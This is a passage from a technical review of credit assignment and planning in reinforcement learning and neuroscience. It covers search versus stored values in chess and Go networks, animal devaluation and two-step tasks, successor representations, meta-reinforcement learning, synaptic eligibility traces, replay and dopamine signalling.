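where d(s) is how often the current policy visits s in the long run. When the agent learns something new about s′, it can use the model to find likely predecessors and update them all. The method resembles expected traces, and its model likewise goes out of date when the policy changes.

In one set of experiments by Chelu and colleagues, states were arranged in layers, and each transition led to the next layer. Backward planning learned the values better when the layers narrowed from 500 states to 50 and then 5, while forward planning did better when they widened from 5 to 50 and then 500. They explain that when layers narrow, one discovery is relevant to many earlier states, whereas when layers widen, an earlier state needs information from many successors before its value can be estimated well.

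Forward and backward planning also differ in how much harm model errors do. A forward model that predicts a nonexistent state pulls the value of a real state towards an imaginary outcome, while a backward model with the same sort of error changes the value of an imaginary state, which does little damage. In a navigation task, random transitions therefore hurt backward planning less than forward planning. Backward planning also sped up learning when rewards were random, until they became so random that the backward model failed too.

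In these experiments planning is a way of assigning credit, so the two are less distinct than the opening of this report suggests. Both directions operate during learning, though, and the agent chooses its actions using the stored q-values.

### How much search a network can store

Go and chess have too many positions for a table, so a program has to store its values in a network that generalizes. In a 2022 essay, Beren Millidge distinguishes direct optimization, which works out an answer to the problem at hand, from amortized optimization, in which a network learns from many solved problems to produce an answer immediately. A chess engine that searches from the current position uses direct optimization, while a network that has learned from millions of searched positions and picks a move in one pass uses amortized optimization.

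AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, uses direct optimization to train an amortized network. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described it in 2017. Its network outputs move probabilities p and a value v. Monte Carlo tree search starts from the current position and repeatedly follows promising or little-explored moves down a tree, has the network evaluate a new position, and averages the result into every move on the way. The program plays against itself with this search. Training then minimizes

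(z − v)² − π·log p + c·‖θ‖²,

where z is 1 or −1 for the winner or loser, π stands for the search's move probabilities, and the last term keeps the weights θ small. Every position in a game gets the same final result z, which is a crude way to assign credit. The finer information about which moves were better comes from the search.

After 40 days of training and 29 million games, Silver and colleagues measured the network's Elo rating with and without search. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about 75 percent of games. With five seconds of search per move, the program reached 5,185. The network alone, playing its most probable move, reached 3,055. That is close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, which used search and had beaten the European champion in 2015, so the network had stored a great deal. But extrapolated to a gap of 2,130 points, the Elo formula implies that the network alone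 would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to store as much chess search as they could in a neural network. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading engine, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion values and would take about 8,864 days on a single processor. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these values, and their program plays the move with the highest predicted value. In fast games on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2,895 against humans but only 2,299 against other programs. In a tournament among programs, it also rated 2,299, compared with 2,711 for the Stockfish setting that had supplied its training data.

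Two programs in the same tournament learned from self-play with search: AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero.

| Program | Most probable move | Best value one move ahead | With 400 search simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Ruoss and colleagues warn against directly comparing programs with different inputs and training. Comparisons within a row are safer, and in those, search adds more than 400 points over the better of the two players without it.

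Networks have since got better at playing without search. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained a network of 191 million parameters on games that Leela had played against itself with search. On a scale that fixes the earlier network's rating at 2,299, theirs reached 2,374 with a single evaluation per move and 2,466 when it compared the values of all legal moves. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, object to the common label "grandmaster-level" for such networks because nobody has tested them at classical time controls. They also argue that imitating a search is the wrong training for a player that won't search. They trained the released Leela network with one-step TD errors on games it played against itself without search. Its accuracy on mate-in-four problems rose from 77 to 81 percent, while its playing strength stayed level or rose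 slightly. A version trained only on puzzles improved most at puzzles but lost roughly 260 Elo points in play.

Search still adds a lot of playing strength in smaller projects. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports 1,658 Elo for a network alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, though the last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points. Sometimes better training adds as much as search. In tests for *CHSM8* (2026), search gained the program ChessLFM about 310 points but made it take 30 times as long per move. The CHSM8 networks, using a single pass per move, played about even with ChessLFM with search, or slightly better.

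### What exact values leave to search for

If the stored values are exact, search is useful only for breaking ties. A sweep leaves v* unchanged, so by the proof above a lookahead of any depth that starts from v* gives v* again. But without discounting, mate in three and mate in five are both certain wins and have the same value, so an agent that picks among equal values can put off the win indefinitely. A discount factor below 1 would give mate in three the higher value. Ruoss and colleagues found that their "searchless" program moved aimlessly in won positions. They fixed this with a search engine, Stockfish, using its choice of move when the program gave each of its top five moves a win probability above 99 percent and Stockfish agreed.

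Lookahead can reduce the error in approximate values. If no value is off by more than ε, a lookahead of k steps is off by at most γ^k·ε, because taking averages and maxima can't increase the largest error and each backup multiplies it by γ. With γ = 0.99, this bound is about 90 percent of ε after ten steps and 37 percent after a hundred. In chess, where γ = 1, the bound stays at ε however deep the search goes. Search can still help there when it reaches the end of the game or positions the network evaluates more accurately.

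Search doesn't always look far enough ahead to find the outcome. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) describe a fortress, a position where the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. Their network estimated a 76 percent chance of a draw. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still evaluated the position as an easy win for the stronger side, and its evaluation stayed that way for more than 100 moves.

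So a trained value function leaves nothing to search for when its values are exact, training covered the states, and there is some way to break ties. (The next section covers what happens when the rewards change.) The gains in the table and in AlphaGo Zero's ratings show that Go and chess networks still get a lot wrong, even after enormous amounts of training. These errors are also a reason for a network to compute more before it answers. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) tests this by training a chess network to predict future moves along with the next one. That network beat one trained on the next move alone by 653 Elo points, and one that used 100 simulations of tree search by 542.

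We can't tell from a network's rating without search whether it has only stored answers or also looks ahead within a single pass. Ruoss and colleagues raise the possibility that a network could carry out successive steps of a search in successive layers. With the number of parameters held fixed, their networks of 8 and 16 layers solved about 80 percent of puzzles, against 55 percent with 2 layers and 41 percent with 4, and 32 layers brought no further gain. These results are consistent with either a search of limited depth or better pattern recognition. Distinguishing between the two requires looking inside the network, as later work on chess networks has tried to do.

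## Stored values against search on new problems, from 2005

A learner can assign credit only to actions it has taken and rewards it has received. If an outcome's worth changes later, the stored values go out of date, and credit assignment can't correct them until the learner acts again and sees the result. Psychologists use this limit to test whether animals plan. They train a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets, then make it dislike the pellets, for instance by pairing them with illness away from the lever. When they return the rat to the lever, they give it no food, so it can't learn the new worth of pressing during the test. The rat should press less if it expects pellets from the lever, but as much as before if it acts on a stored value.

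### Levers, boxes and food

Suppose an agent has two levers. The left one opens a blue box with a pellet worth 10, and the right one opens a green box with sugar water worth 6. Without discounting, the agent learns values of 10 for the left lever and 6 for the right. It then finds out, away from the levers, that pellets are now worth 0. On its next visit, a planner predicts that the left lever leads to the blue box and the pellet, compares 0 with 6, and presses the right lever. An agent that picks the higher stored value presses the left lever, because its stored values are still 10 and 6.

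How long the agent keeps pressing left depends on how it assigns credit. With one-step Q-learning and a step size of 0.1, it presses left 14 times before that lever's value drops below 6, because the blue box has to lose value first. If each update uses the full return, it presses left 5 times. If the step size is also 1, it presses left once. Better credit assignment can't eliminate that last mistake, because the agent has to press the lever before it has an outcome to credit.

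The agent could avoid even that mistake by replaying its stored transitions before it returns, which would update the lever's value to reflect the pellet's new value. But such replay is a form of background planning, as in Dyna.

### When stored values should win

Real rats use both stored values and search. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) reviews experiments in which moderately trained rats pressed a lever less once the food had lost its value, while extensively trained rats kept pressing. Even extensively trained rats stayed sensitive to the loss of value when they had two actions that led to two different foods. Entering the food tray, the last action before the reward, also stayed sensitive, though the evidence for this was weaker.

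To explain the pattern, Daw and colleagues modelled the brain as having two controllers. One searches a tree of predicted outcomes, and the other stores values learned by temporal-difference learning. Each controller estimates the value of every action, along with a variance that measures its uncertainty, and the brain uses the estimate with the smaller variance. Early in training, search gives the less uncertain estimates, because a single observation immediately affects the value of every action that leads to it, whereas bootstrapping updates the values of earlier actions slowly. But each step of search adds some computational error, so for a lever two steps from the food, the stored values become less uncertain than search after enough training. With two levers and two foods, the same amount of experience has to cover more actions, and search keeps its advantage.

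The simulations reproduced the pattern in the rats, although the model was meant to match it only qualitatively. The result for overtrained rats depends on assuming that search makes errors, since a perfect search would never be less certain than stored values. The model also assumes that tasks may change at any time, so old experience counts for less and neither controller ever becomes fully certain. Under these assumptions, a varied task favours search, as it does in the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues.

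### The two-step task

A rat can go through devaluation only once per food, which yields little data. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that provides a similar test on every trial. Seventeen people each did 201 trials. On each trial, they first chose between two options, A and B. A led to state X 70 percent of the time and to state Y otherwise, and B did the reverse. In X or Y they chose again between two options, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances drifted slowly, while the 70/30 transition probabilities stayed fixed.

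Simple reinforcement and planning predict different choices after a rare transition. Suppose someone chooses A, lands in Y and wins. Simple reinforcement makes A more attractive. A planner raises its estimate for Y instead. If that estimate rises by 0.2, the value of B rises by 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and that of A by only 0.06. The planner is therefore more likely to switch to B. A planner's tendency to repeat its first choice depends on the combination of reward and transition, rather than on reward alone as in simple reinforcement.

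People showed both effects. Daw and colleagues fitted a hybrid in which the value of each first choice is

w·(value from planning) + (1 − w)·(stored value),

and found a median w of 0.39. Brain scans also suggested that the two are less separate than the 2005 model had assumed. Activity in the ventral striatum, which researchers had associated with stored values alone, reflected a mixture of both. The hybrid remains a standard point of comparison, and *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simplified version as a baseline.

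The original task, however, gives hardly any reason to plan. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated optimally tuned agents on it. The planner was rewarded on 55.7 percent of trials and the simple reinforcement learner on 55.8 percent, compared with 50 percent for random choices. They then made transitions more reliable, removed the second choice and widened the gap between good and bad states. With these changes, the planner was rewarded on 64.9 percent of trials and the simple learner on 59.4 percent. Later experiments with trained networks use similar versions.

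### Storing where actions lead

Between a stored value and a search lies the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. The agent stores how often it expects to visit each later state, with discounting, and keeps the rewards in a separate list. If T is the matrix of transition probabilities under the agent's current policy, the table of expected visits is

M = I + γ·T + γ²·T² + … = (I − γ·T)^{−1},

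and the values are v = M·r, where r lists the reward in each state. This has the same form as the table Z of expected eligibility traces, but M runs forwards, from each state to those that usually follow it. The agent can learn M by temporal differences, with visits in place of rewards:

M(s, x) ← M(s, x) + α·[ 1(s = x) + γ·M(s′, x) − M(s, x) ],

where 1(s = x) is 1 if s is x and 0 otherwise.

*Reward Bases* points out that an agent that has M can recompute all its values as soon as r changes. In the example, M records that the left lever leads to one pellet. When the pellet's worth drops to 0, the lever's value becomes 1 × 0 = 0, and the agent presses right without searching.

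Now suppose pellets are still worth 10, but someone puts the agent directly into the boxes, where it finds that their contents have been swapped. The agent updates the rows of M for the two boxes. It hasn't pressed a lever since, so the row for the left lever still leads to the pellet. Only a planner connects the left lever to the blue box and the blue box to its new contents.

| Agent | Pellets become worthless | Boxes swap contents |
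|---|---|---|
| Stored values | Left 10, right 6: presses left (wrong) | Left 10, right 6: presses left (wrong) |
| Successor representation | Left 0, right 6: presses right | Left 10, right 6: presses left (wrong) |
| Planner | Left 0, right 6: presses right | Left 6, right 10: presses right |

Even changed rewards can defeat the successor representation if they call for different choices further along the route, because T assumes the old policy.

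Experimenters have run both tests on people. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a design in which participants see two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward. They then see only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the third pictures swapped, and choose between the two starting pictures. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites experiments by Ida Momennejad and colleagues in which people had trouble adjusting to changed transitions, as the successor representation predicts. But a planner that updates its model slowly would have the same trouble. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* therefore compares human choices with simulations of both the successor representation and planning, including a planner that learns new rewards three times as fast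 as new transitions.

### A learning procedure inside the network

So far, adapting before trying again has required either planning or stored knowledge of where actions lead. Meta-reinforcement learning complicates this, because model-free training produces networks that adapt in a way that looks like planning. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on long series of related tasks using actor-critic, a policy gradient method with a learned value function. Each episode was a new task, and at each step the network received its last action and the resulting reward as inputs. They froze the weights during testing, so the network could store what it learned about a new task only in its activity.

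In one task, the network chose five times among eleven slot-machine arms. One of the first ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount revealed which arm paid 5. An agent that pulls the eleventh arm first gets 0.55 on average, then 5 four times, for a total of 20.55. An agent that ignores the eleventh arm, tries the others in turn until one pays 5, and then keeps pulling that one averages a total of 11. But if training credited each choice only with its own reward, the eleventh arm would look worst, at 0.55 against an average of 1.4 for the rest. Training credited each choice with later rewards too, and the network learned to pull the eleventh arm first and then go straight to the best one.

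Training also had to assign credit to the network's memory. It sent gradients back through all five steps, which could strengthen the connections that carried the clue from the first choice to the second. Over many episodes, both kinds of credit train the network to carry out, in its activity, a procedure for gathering and using information. This procedure can learn much faster than the training that produced it. In later experiments reported in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018), a network adapted to changing odds at learning rates orders of magnitude above the 0.00005 used in its training.

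The 2016 experiments included a version of the two-step task. In every episode, option A led to state X 75 percent of the time, and option B led to state Y equally often. One state gave a reward 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, and these roles were reassigned in each episode. With its weights frozen, the network tended to switch options after a rare transition that ended in a reward, as a planner would. The 2018 paper by Wang and colleagues repeated the result and also examined the network's reward prediction errors. A planning algorithm's errors accounted for 89 percent of their variance, and a model-free algorithm's errors for almost none. *Been There, Done That* (2018) describes the network as having learned model-based control.

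### Counting instead of searching

Akam and colleagues had already shown how an agent can produce this pattern without lookahead. Their "reward-as-cue" agent uses the last trial as a cue and learns how to respond to it, such as "after a reward in Y, choose B". Four such rules cover every case. Their "latent-state" agent estimates which state is currently the good one and has a fixed response to each estimate. Its behaviour was very similar to a planner's.

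The best possible strategy in the 2016 version of the task is to keep a simple count. A reward in X or a miss in Y multiplies the odds that X is the good state by nine, and a miss in X or a reward in Y divides them by nine. An agent can therefore add 1 for each event that favors X, subtract 1 for each that favors Y, and choose A when the total is above zero. Every trial is equally informative whichever state it leads to, so the agent has no reason to explore. The transitions were the same in every episode, so training could fix the rule that a positive count means A. A network that keeps such a count has learned how to learn about the task, but it doesn't search, so it isn't a mesa-optimizer.

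Wang and colleagues suspected in 2016 that their network worked this way. The 2018 paper partly addressed this by examining how events up to five trials back affected each choice. According to the paper, this analysis rules out one model-free alternative. It does not settle whether the network used the latent-state strategy. Li and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained networks of the same kind and fitted several strategies to them. Planning and latent-state models fitted best overall, but only the latent-state model matched the networks' choice probabilities trial by trial, and the networks moved closer to it with more training. For this task, at least, the evidence favours a learned summary of history over search.

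A common remedy is to change the transitions as well. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version in which A and B occasionally swap destinations, so that "reward in Y, choose B" stops being reliable. This works less well for a network trained on many swaps. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022), for example, trained an agent for 16,000 episodes with such reversals and gave it an input showing which arrangement applied, so the agent needed to store only one set of responses for each arrangement. Model-based choices under these conditions are therefore weak evidence of search.

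*CogBench* (2024) uses the two-step task to measure the "model-basedness" of language models, by testing whether their choices depend on the last second-stage state and its reward. The same caution applies here, because a language model that followed the four reward-as-cue rules would also score as model-based.

### Variety that rules can't cover

When a task recurs in the same few forms, good credit assignment can solve the learning problem and leave little need for search. Even adapting to a new episode may require only a count. Choosing actions becomes a problem again when there are too many arrangements to store.

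Suppose there are ten levers, ten boxes and ten foods. At the start of each episode, the agent sees which lever opens which box, which food is in each box, and what each food is currently worth. There are 10! × 10!, or about 13 trillion, ways to match levers to boxes and boxes to foods. No network could store the best lever for each of them, but one could do a small internal search by following every lever to its food and comparing the ten values. Better credit assignment would not make this search unnecessary, but it might help a network learn it, just as credit across trials helped in learning to use the eleventh arm.

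Wang and colleagues likewise expected more diverse training to produce more explicit planning. They cite 2007 work in which Roman Ilin and colleagues trained recurrent networks on random mazes. Those networks learned to approximate dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes value iteration. A later section covers the same question for current systems playing interactive games with unfamiliar rules.

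## Eligibility traces at synapses, from 2007

Animals also have to connect their actions with rewards that come later. A spike, the electrical pulse a neuron sends, lasts a few milliseconds, but food may come seconds after the movement that led to it. By then the neurons that produced the movement have stopped firing, or have fired again for other reasons.

Klopf's idea of a fading mark at the synapse, the connection through which one neuron influences another, survives in what theorists now call three-factor rules. The first factor is the activity x_j of the sending neuron and the second is the state y_i of the receiving neuron. Together they leave a mark e_ij that has no effect by itself. The third factor, M(t), is a later signal such as dopamine, a chemical that reaches many synapses at once and turns the mark into a change in the synapse's strength w_ij. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues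 (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, write the rule as

de_ij/dt = η·f(x_j)·g(y_i) − e_ij/τ

dw_ij/dt = e_ij·M(t).

Here η is a learning rate, f and g are functions that depend on the type of neuron, and τ sets how fast the mark fades. The strength stays the same if M is zero, and a marked synapse gets weaker if M is negative. This rule is close to the backward view of TD(λ), with M in place of the TD error.

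With τ = 1 second, 37 percent of the mark remains after one second, 14 percent after two and 0.7 percent after five. Gerstner and colleagues explain why theorists expected τ to be near this value. If a baby reaches for a bottle three times, about once a second, and gets it on the third try, a mark that lasts much less than a second is gone before the milk arrives, while one that lasts much longer strengthens the two failed attempts almost as much as the successful one. Gerstner and colleagues put the useful range for such actions at 0.2 to 2 seconds, which was a guess until experimenters could measure it.

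### One synapse among eighty thousand

In *Solving the Distal Reward Problem through Linkage of STDP and Dopamine Signaling*, Izhikevich (2007) showed that such a rule can work in a noisy network. Psychologists call credit assignment across a delay the "distal reward problem". STDP stands for spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if the order is reversed. In Izhikevich's model, these near-coincidences change only the mark, and dopamine then converts the mark into a change in the synapse's strength.

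In a patent with the same title, Izhikevich (2012) describes the network as having 1,000 neurons, each firing about once a second, and 100,000 synapses. Only the excitatory synapses, about 80,000 of them, could change strength. He picked one of these and set its strength to zero. Whenever its receiving neuron happened to fire within 10 milliseconds after its sending neuron, the whole network got a burst of dopamine one to three seconds later. In 42 of 50 runs, the chosen synapse reached its maximum strength within an hour of simulated time, after about 40 rewards.

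All the neurons keep firing during the wait, but two neurons that each fire once a second fire within 50 milliseconds of each other only about once every 20 seconds. The mark therefore usually lasts until the dopamine arrives. Other synapses also carry marks then, but their neurons fire in random order, so over many rewards their gains and losses nearly cancel, leaving a slight net loss. In another simulation, the network learned to give one of two responses to a stimulus, choosing the rewarded response nearly 80 percent of the time in under 100 trials. When the reward moved to the other response, the network switched in under 50 trials.

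These tasks contain a lot of unrelated activity but no unrelated rewards. In the key example, the noise comes from apples, which are themselves rewards, and precise spike timing would not reduce that noise. Izhikevich also noted that there was no direct evidence for or against the model, and offered it as a prediction.

### Measuring the marks

The first evidence came from insects. In mammals, experimenters began with brain slices, where they can control each factor separately. Yagishita and colleagues (2014), in *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity of dendritic spines*, studied neurons from the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, which receives dopamine and helps select actions. They released glutamate, the chemical a sending neuron would release, next to a single spine, the tiny bump that forms the receiving side of a synapse, and immediately made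 the neuron fire three spikes. They did this ten times in one second, and at various times they used light to make dopamine fibres fire for 0.3 seconds. After they repeated this whole sequence 15 times, the spine had grown only if the dopamine came between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the start of the glutamate input. The window closes because an enzyme quickly breaks down a messenger molecule that dopamine needs for its effect.

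*Distinct Eligibility Traces for LTP and LTD in Cortical Synapses* (He, Huertas and colleagues, 2015) found two kinds of eligibility trace in slices of visual and prefrontal cortex, one for long-term potentiation (LTP), the lasting strengthening of a synapse, and one for long-term depression (LTD), its lasting weakening. When the sending neuron fired first, norepinephrine given up to 5 seconds later strengthened the synapse, but at 10 seconds it had no effect. When the receiving neuron fired first, serotonin given up to 2.5 seconds later weakened the synapse, but at 5 seconds it had no effect. Neither chemical worked when given immediately before the neurons fired, so, as the theory requires, the chemical has to come after the firing. *Norepinephrine potentiates and serotonin depresses visual cortical responses by transforming eligibility traces* (2022) extended the result to the visual responses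 of living mice.

In the hippocampus, a region important for memory of places and events, the marks seem to last longer. Brzosko, Schultz and Paulsen (2015), in *Retroactive modulation of spike timing-dependent plasticity by dopamine*, made the receiving neuron fire 20 milliseconds before the sending one, 100 times over about eight minutes. This pairing alone weakened the synapse to 60 to 75 percent of its original strength. If dopamine arrived within a minute of the last pairing, the synapse instead strengthened to 169 percent. Dopamine after ten minutes only cancelled the weakening, and after thirty it had no effect. It also did nothing to unpaired synapses, or to paired ones that stayed inactive while it was present.

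Brzosko and colleagues argue that a one-second window in the striatum can't explain how rats, pigeons, monkeys and people learn across longer delays. But they applied dopamine for ten minutes or more, so their experiment doesn't show what a brief reward signal would do after a minute. Gerstner and colleagues suspect that the experiment measured consolidation, the process that makes recent synaptic changes permanent, rather than credit for a particular action.

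| Tissue | Later signal | Effect | Still works after | Fails after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striatum | Dopamine | Strengthens | 1 s | 4 s |
| Cortex, sender fires first | Norepinephrine | Strengthens | 5 s | 10 s |
| Cortex, receiver fires first | Serotonin | Weakens | 2.5 s | 5 s |
| Hippocampus, receiver fires first | Dopamine | Turns weakening into strengthening | 1 min | 10 min |
| Hippocampus, input without spikes | Plateau potential | Strengthens | about 2 s | not fixed by these tests |
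| Consolidation tags | Dopamine and other signals | Preserves a change already made | up to about 1 h | beyond about 1 h |

The delays in the table are measured from the end of the pairing, so the striatal figures differ slightly from those of Yagishita and colleagues.

### Place fields that point ahead

The plateau potential in the table is a long electrical event inside one neuron, and it triggers a more unusual kind of learning. Many hippocampal neurons are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot, the cell's place field. In *Behavioral time scale synaptic plasticity underlies CA1 place fields*, Bittner, Milstein and colleagues (2017) found that a single plateau potential can give a mouse's neuron a new place field in one trial. It strengthens inputs that were active seconds before or after it, even if they did not make the neuron fire. In slices, five pairings were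 enough for a large effect, while Brzosko and colleagues used 100.

The new field starts before the spot where the plateau occurred. *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* (2022) describes how the distance between the two depends on how fast the animal was running, as one would expect if the mark lasts for a fixed time. On the next lap the neuron fires before the animal reaches that spot, so in a sense it predicts what comes next, much as a successor representation does. A mark that lasts a few seconds is enough to produce this prediction, without any simulation of the future.

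Researchers disagree about whether this is a three-factor rule. Gerstner and colleagues treated the plateau as the third factor, assumed that the mark needs both input and some voltage in the receiving neuron, and proposed testing this by controlling the voltage. *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* (2021) manipulated the voltage and found that the change depends on the synapse's existing strength, with weak inputs growing and strong ones shrinking. *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields* (2021) therefore models the process with two factors, the plateau and a mark left by the input alone. A later model, *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)* (2025), treats the plateaus as arriving more or less at random. In this model, the synapse stores sequences of experience whether or not they led to a reward, so the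 rule serves to learn about the world as much as to assign credit.

### One reward, two choices

None of this shows that traces affect what an animal does. In 2019, Marco Lehmann and colleagues tested whether they affect human choices. People pressed buttons to move through a series of pictures until they reached a goal picture. In the first round, the experimenters made sure everyone saw the same pictures, whatever they pressed. People's choices in the second round showed what they had learned from a single reward.

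After a single reward, people tended to repeat the last two choices they had made before the goal, whereas one-step TD learning would credit only the last one. Their pupils, which respond to changes in how valuable or surprising a picture is, also reacted differently to the earlier picture after that reward. The estimated trace lasted on the order of ten seconds.

People might instead have remembered the route and planned along it, but when Lehmann and colleagues compared several algorithms, those with a trace fitted the choices best. I still wouldn't call the synaptic explanation established, because ordinary memory of the last few pictures could act as a trace without any mark at a synapse.

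 Memory over minutes or hours needs a different explanation in any case.

### Illness hours after a meal

In experiments from 1966, John Garcia and colleagues let rats drink sweetened water and then made them ill. The rats avoided the sweet taste from then on, even when the illness came an hour or so later, and other researchers soon extended the delay to several hours. An eligibility trace with τ = 5 seconds would shrink to about six millionths of its initial size after one minute. Making τ much larger would also give credit to everything else the rat did in those hours.

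Rats seem to avoid that problem by considering few possible causes. Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats sweet water while a light flashed and a clicker sounded at every lick. Rats that became ill later avoided the taste but not the light and noise, while rats that got electric shocks avoided the light and noise but not the taste. A rat that connects illness only with tastes, and mostly with new ones, can ignore most of what happened before it became ill. In the key example, this would be like knowing in advance that only keys can produce the final 10.

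In 2025, Christopher Zimmerman, Ilana Witten and colleagues reported a likely way for the brain to link a taste with a later illness. They recorded neurons in the amygdala of mice that had tasted a new flavour, then stimulated the hindbrain neurons that signal illness. This reactivated the amygdala neurons that had responded to the flavour. The more strongly a neuron was reactivated, the more its response to the flavour grew later. If the illness signal brings back the earlier activity, a short synaptic trace can link the two events, and only the memory of the flavour has to last for the whole delay.

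### Replay in both directions

The hippocampus also replays earlier activity. When a rat pauses in a maze, its place cells often fire in the order they would along a path through it, but within a fraction of a second. David Foster and Matthew Wilson reported in 2006 that after a run the order is often reversed, from the reward back to the start, which looks like credit assignment. Kamran Diba and György Buzsáki found in 2007 that forward sequences, which look like planning, are more common before a run.

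Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed in 2018 that both come from one rule. They treat each step of replay as a value backup of the kind Dyna makes, and ask which backup would most increase the agent's future reward. Suppose a backup changes the agent's policy in one state x from π_old to π_new. The benefit for an agent now in state s is

Gain(x) × Need(x), where

Gain(x) = Σ_a [π_new(a|x) − π_old(a|x)]·q_new(x, a)

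Need(x) = Σ_i γ^i·P(s_{t+i} = x | s_t = s).

Gain is how much a backup improves the agent's choice each time it is in state x. Need is the discounted number of times the agent will be in x, given by one entry of the successor representation M. A backup that changes a value without changing any choice has zero gain.

An agent moves through a corridor with places A, B and C. At each place it can go on or leave, and leaving ends the run with nothing. Going on from C brings a reward of 10. The agent doesn't know this yet and chooses at random, but it happens to reach the reward. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The next run will start at A, so the needs are 1 for A, 0.9 × ½ = 0.45 for B and 0.45² = 0.2025 for C. At first only a backup at C has a gain, because A and B lead to places whose stored values are still zero. That backup makes the agent always go on from C, for a gain of 10 − 5 = 5 and a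 benefit of 5 × 0.2025 ≈ 1.01. A backup at B then has a gain of 4.5, and after that one at A has a gain of 4.05. The backups therefore happen in the order C, B, A, which is reverse replay.

If the agent instead stands at A and a backup at any of the three places would have a gain of 1, the benefits at A, B and C are 1, 0.45 and 0.2025, so the agent backs up A first. Once the agent always goes on from A, the need for B rises to 0.9 and the need for C to 0.405, so it backs up B next and then C, which is forward replay. The operation is the same in both cases, and only the balance of gain and need differs.

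The rule also accounts for the results of a 2016 experiment in which Ellen Ambrose, Brad Pfeiffer and Foster changed the size of a reward. Larger rewards led to more reverse replay, while forward replay stayed about the same. But an agent can't calculate the exact gain of a backup without first making it, so Mattar and Daw's rule describes an ideal that a brain could at best approximate.

Other findings fit less well. In 2021, Anna Gillespie and colleagues found that replay in rats favoured previously rewarded places and didn't predict where the rats would go next. Caitlin Mallory, John Widloski and Foster reported in 2025 that for about three seconds after a rat stops, replay avoids the path it has just taken. They attribute this to fatigue in neurons that have recently fired. A rat that has just found food would often benefit most from replaying that path, so the order of replay can't depend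 on usefulness alone.

### What dopamine signals

Most of the models above treat dopamine as a TD error. That view dates from the 1990s, when Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in monkeys respond to unexpected rewards, then to cues that predict them, and become less active than usual when an expected reward doesn't come. Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues challenged it in 2022. They proposed that animals learn by looking back from an important event to what came before it, and checking whether the earlier event precedes the important one more often than chance would predict. In their account, dopamine signals that an event has causes worth learning.

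A simplified version works well on the key. Every final reward of 10 follows a key, while only half of all episodes contain one, so the key stands out by 1 − ½ = ½. An apple at any given step comes before the final reward half the time and occurs in half of all episodes, so it stands out by zero on average. Bayes' rule turns the backward probability into a forward one:

P(reward | key) = P(key | reward)·P(reward)/P(key) = 1 × ½ ÷ ½ = 1.

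The animal still has to remember the key for 97 steps, and in Jeong and colleagues' full model that memory is itself an eligibility trace.

In one of their tests, mice received sugar water at random times. The dopamine response to the sugar grew as the mice got used to this, whereas a prediction error should not grow. Supporters of the TD account have responded with their own experiments. Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues reported in 2022 that the dopamine response moves gradually from the reward back towards the cue during learning, as TD learning predicts. In 2025, Lechen Qian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues trained mice on an odour followed by a reward, then added extra rewards between trials. The response to the odour fell when the extra rewards came without warning, but fell much less when a second odour came before them. In both cases the first odour precedes a smaller share of all rewards,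 so a measure based only on which cues preceded rewards should fall equally. A TD model whose states represent the wait between trials predicted the difference.

*Learning to Express Reward Prediction Error-like Dopaminergic Activity Requires Plastic Representations of Time* (2023) argues that the brain must learn to represent the time between cue and reward before dopamine activity can resemble a reward prediction error. Its model has separate eligibility traces for strengthening and weakening synapses, as in the experiments of He and colleagues.

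The backward account has gained support too. In 2026, Dennis Burke, Namboodiri and colleagues reported that mice whose rewards came about ten times further apart needed about a tenth as many to learn, so total learning over a given period was roughly the same. A backward learner that adjusts its learning rate to the time between rewards predicts this, but TD learning with a fixed step size per trial doesn't. Neither side has a model that explains all of these results.

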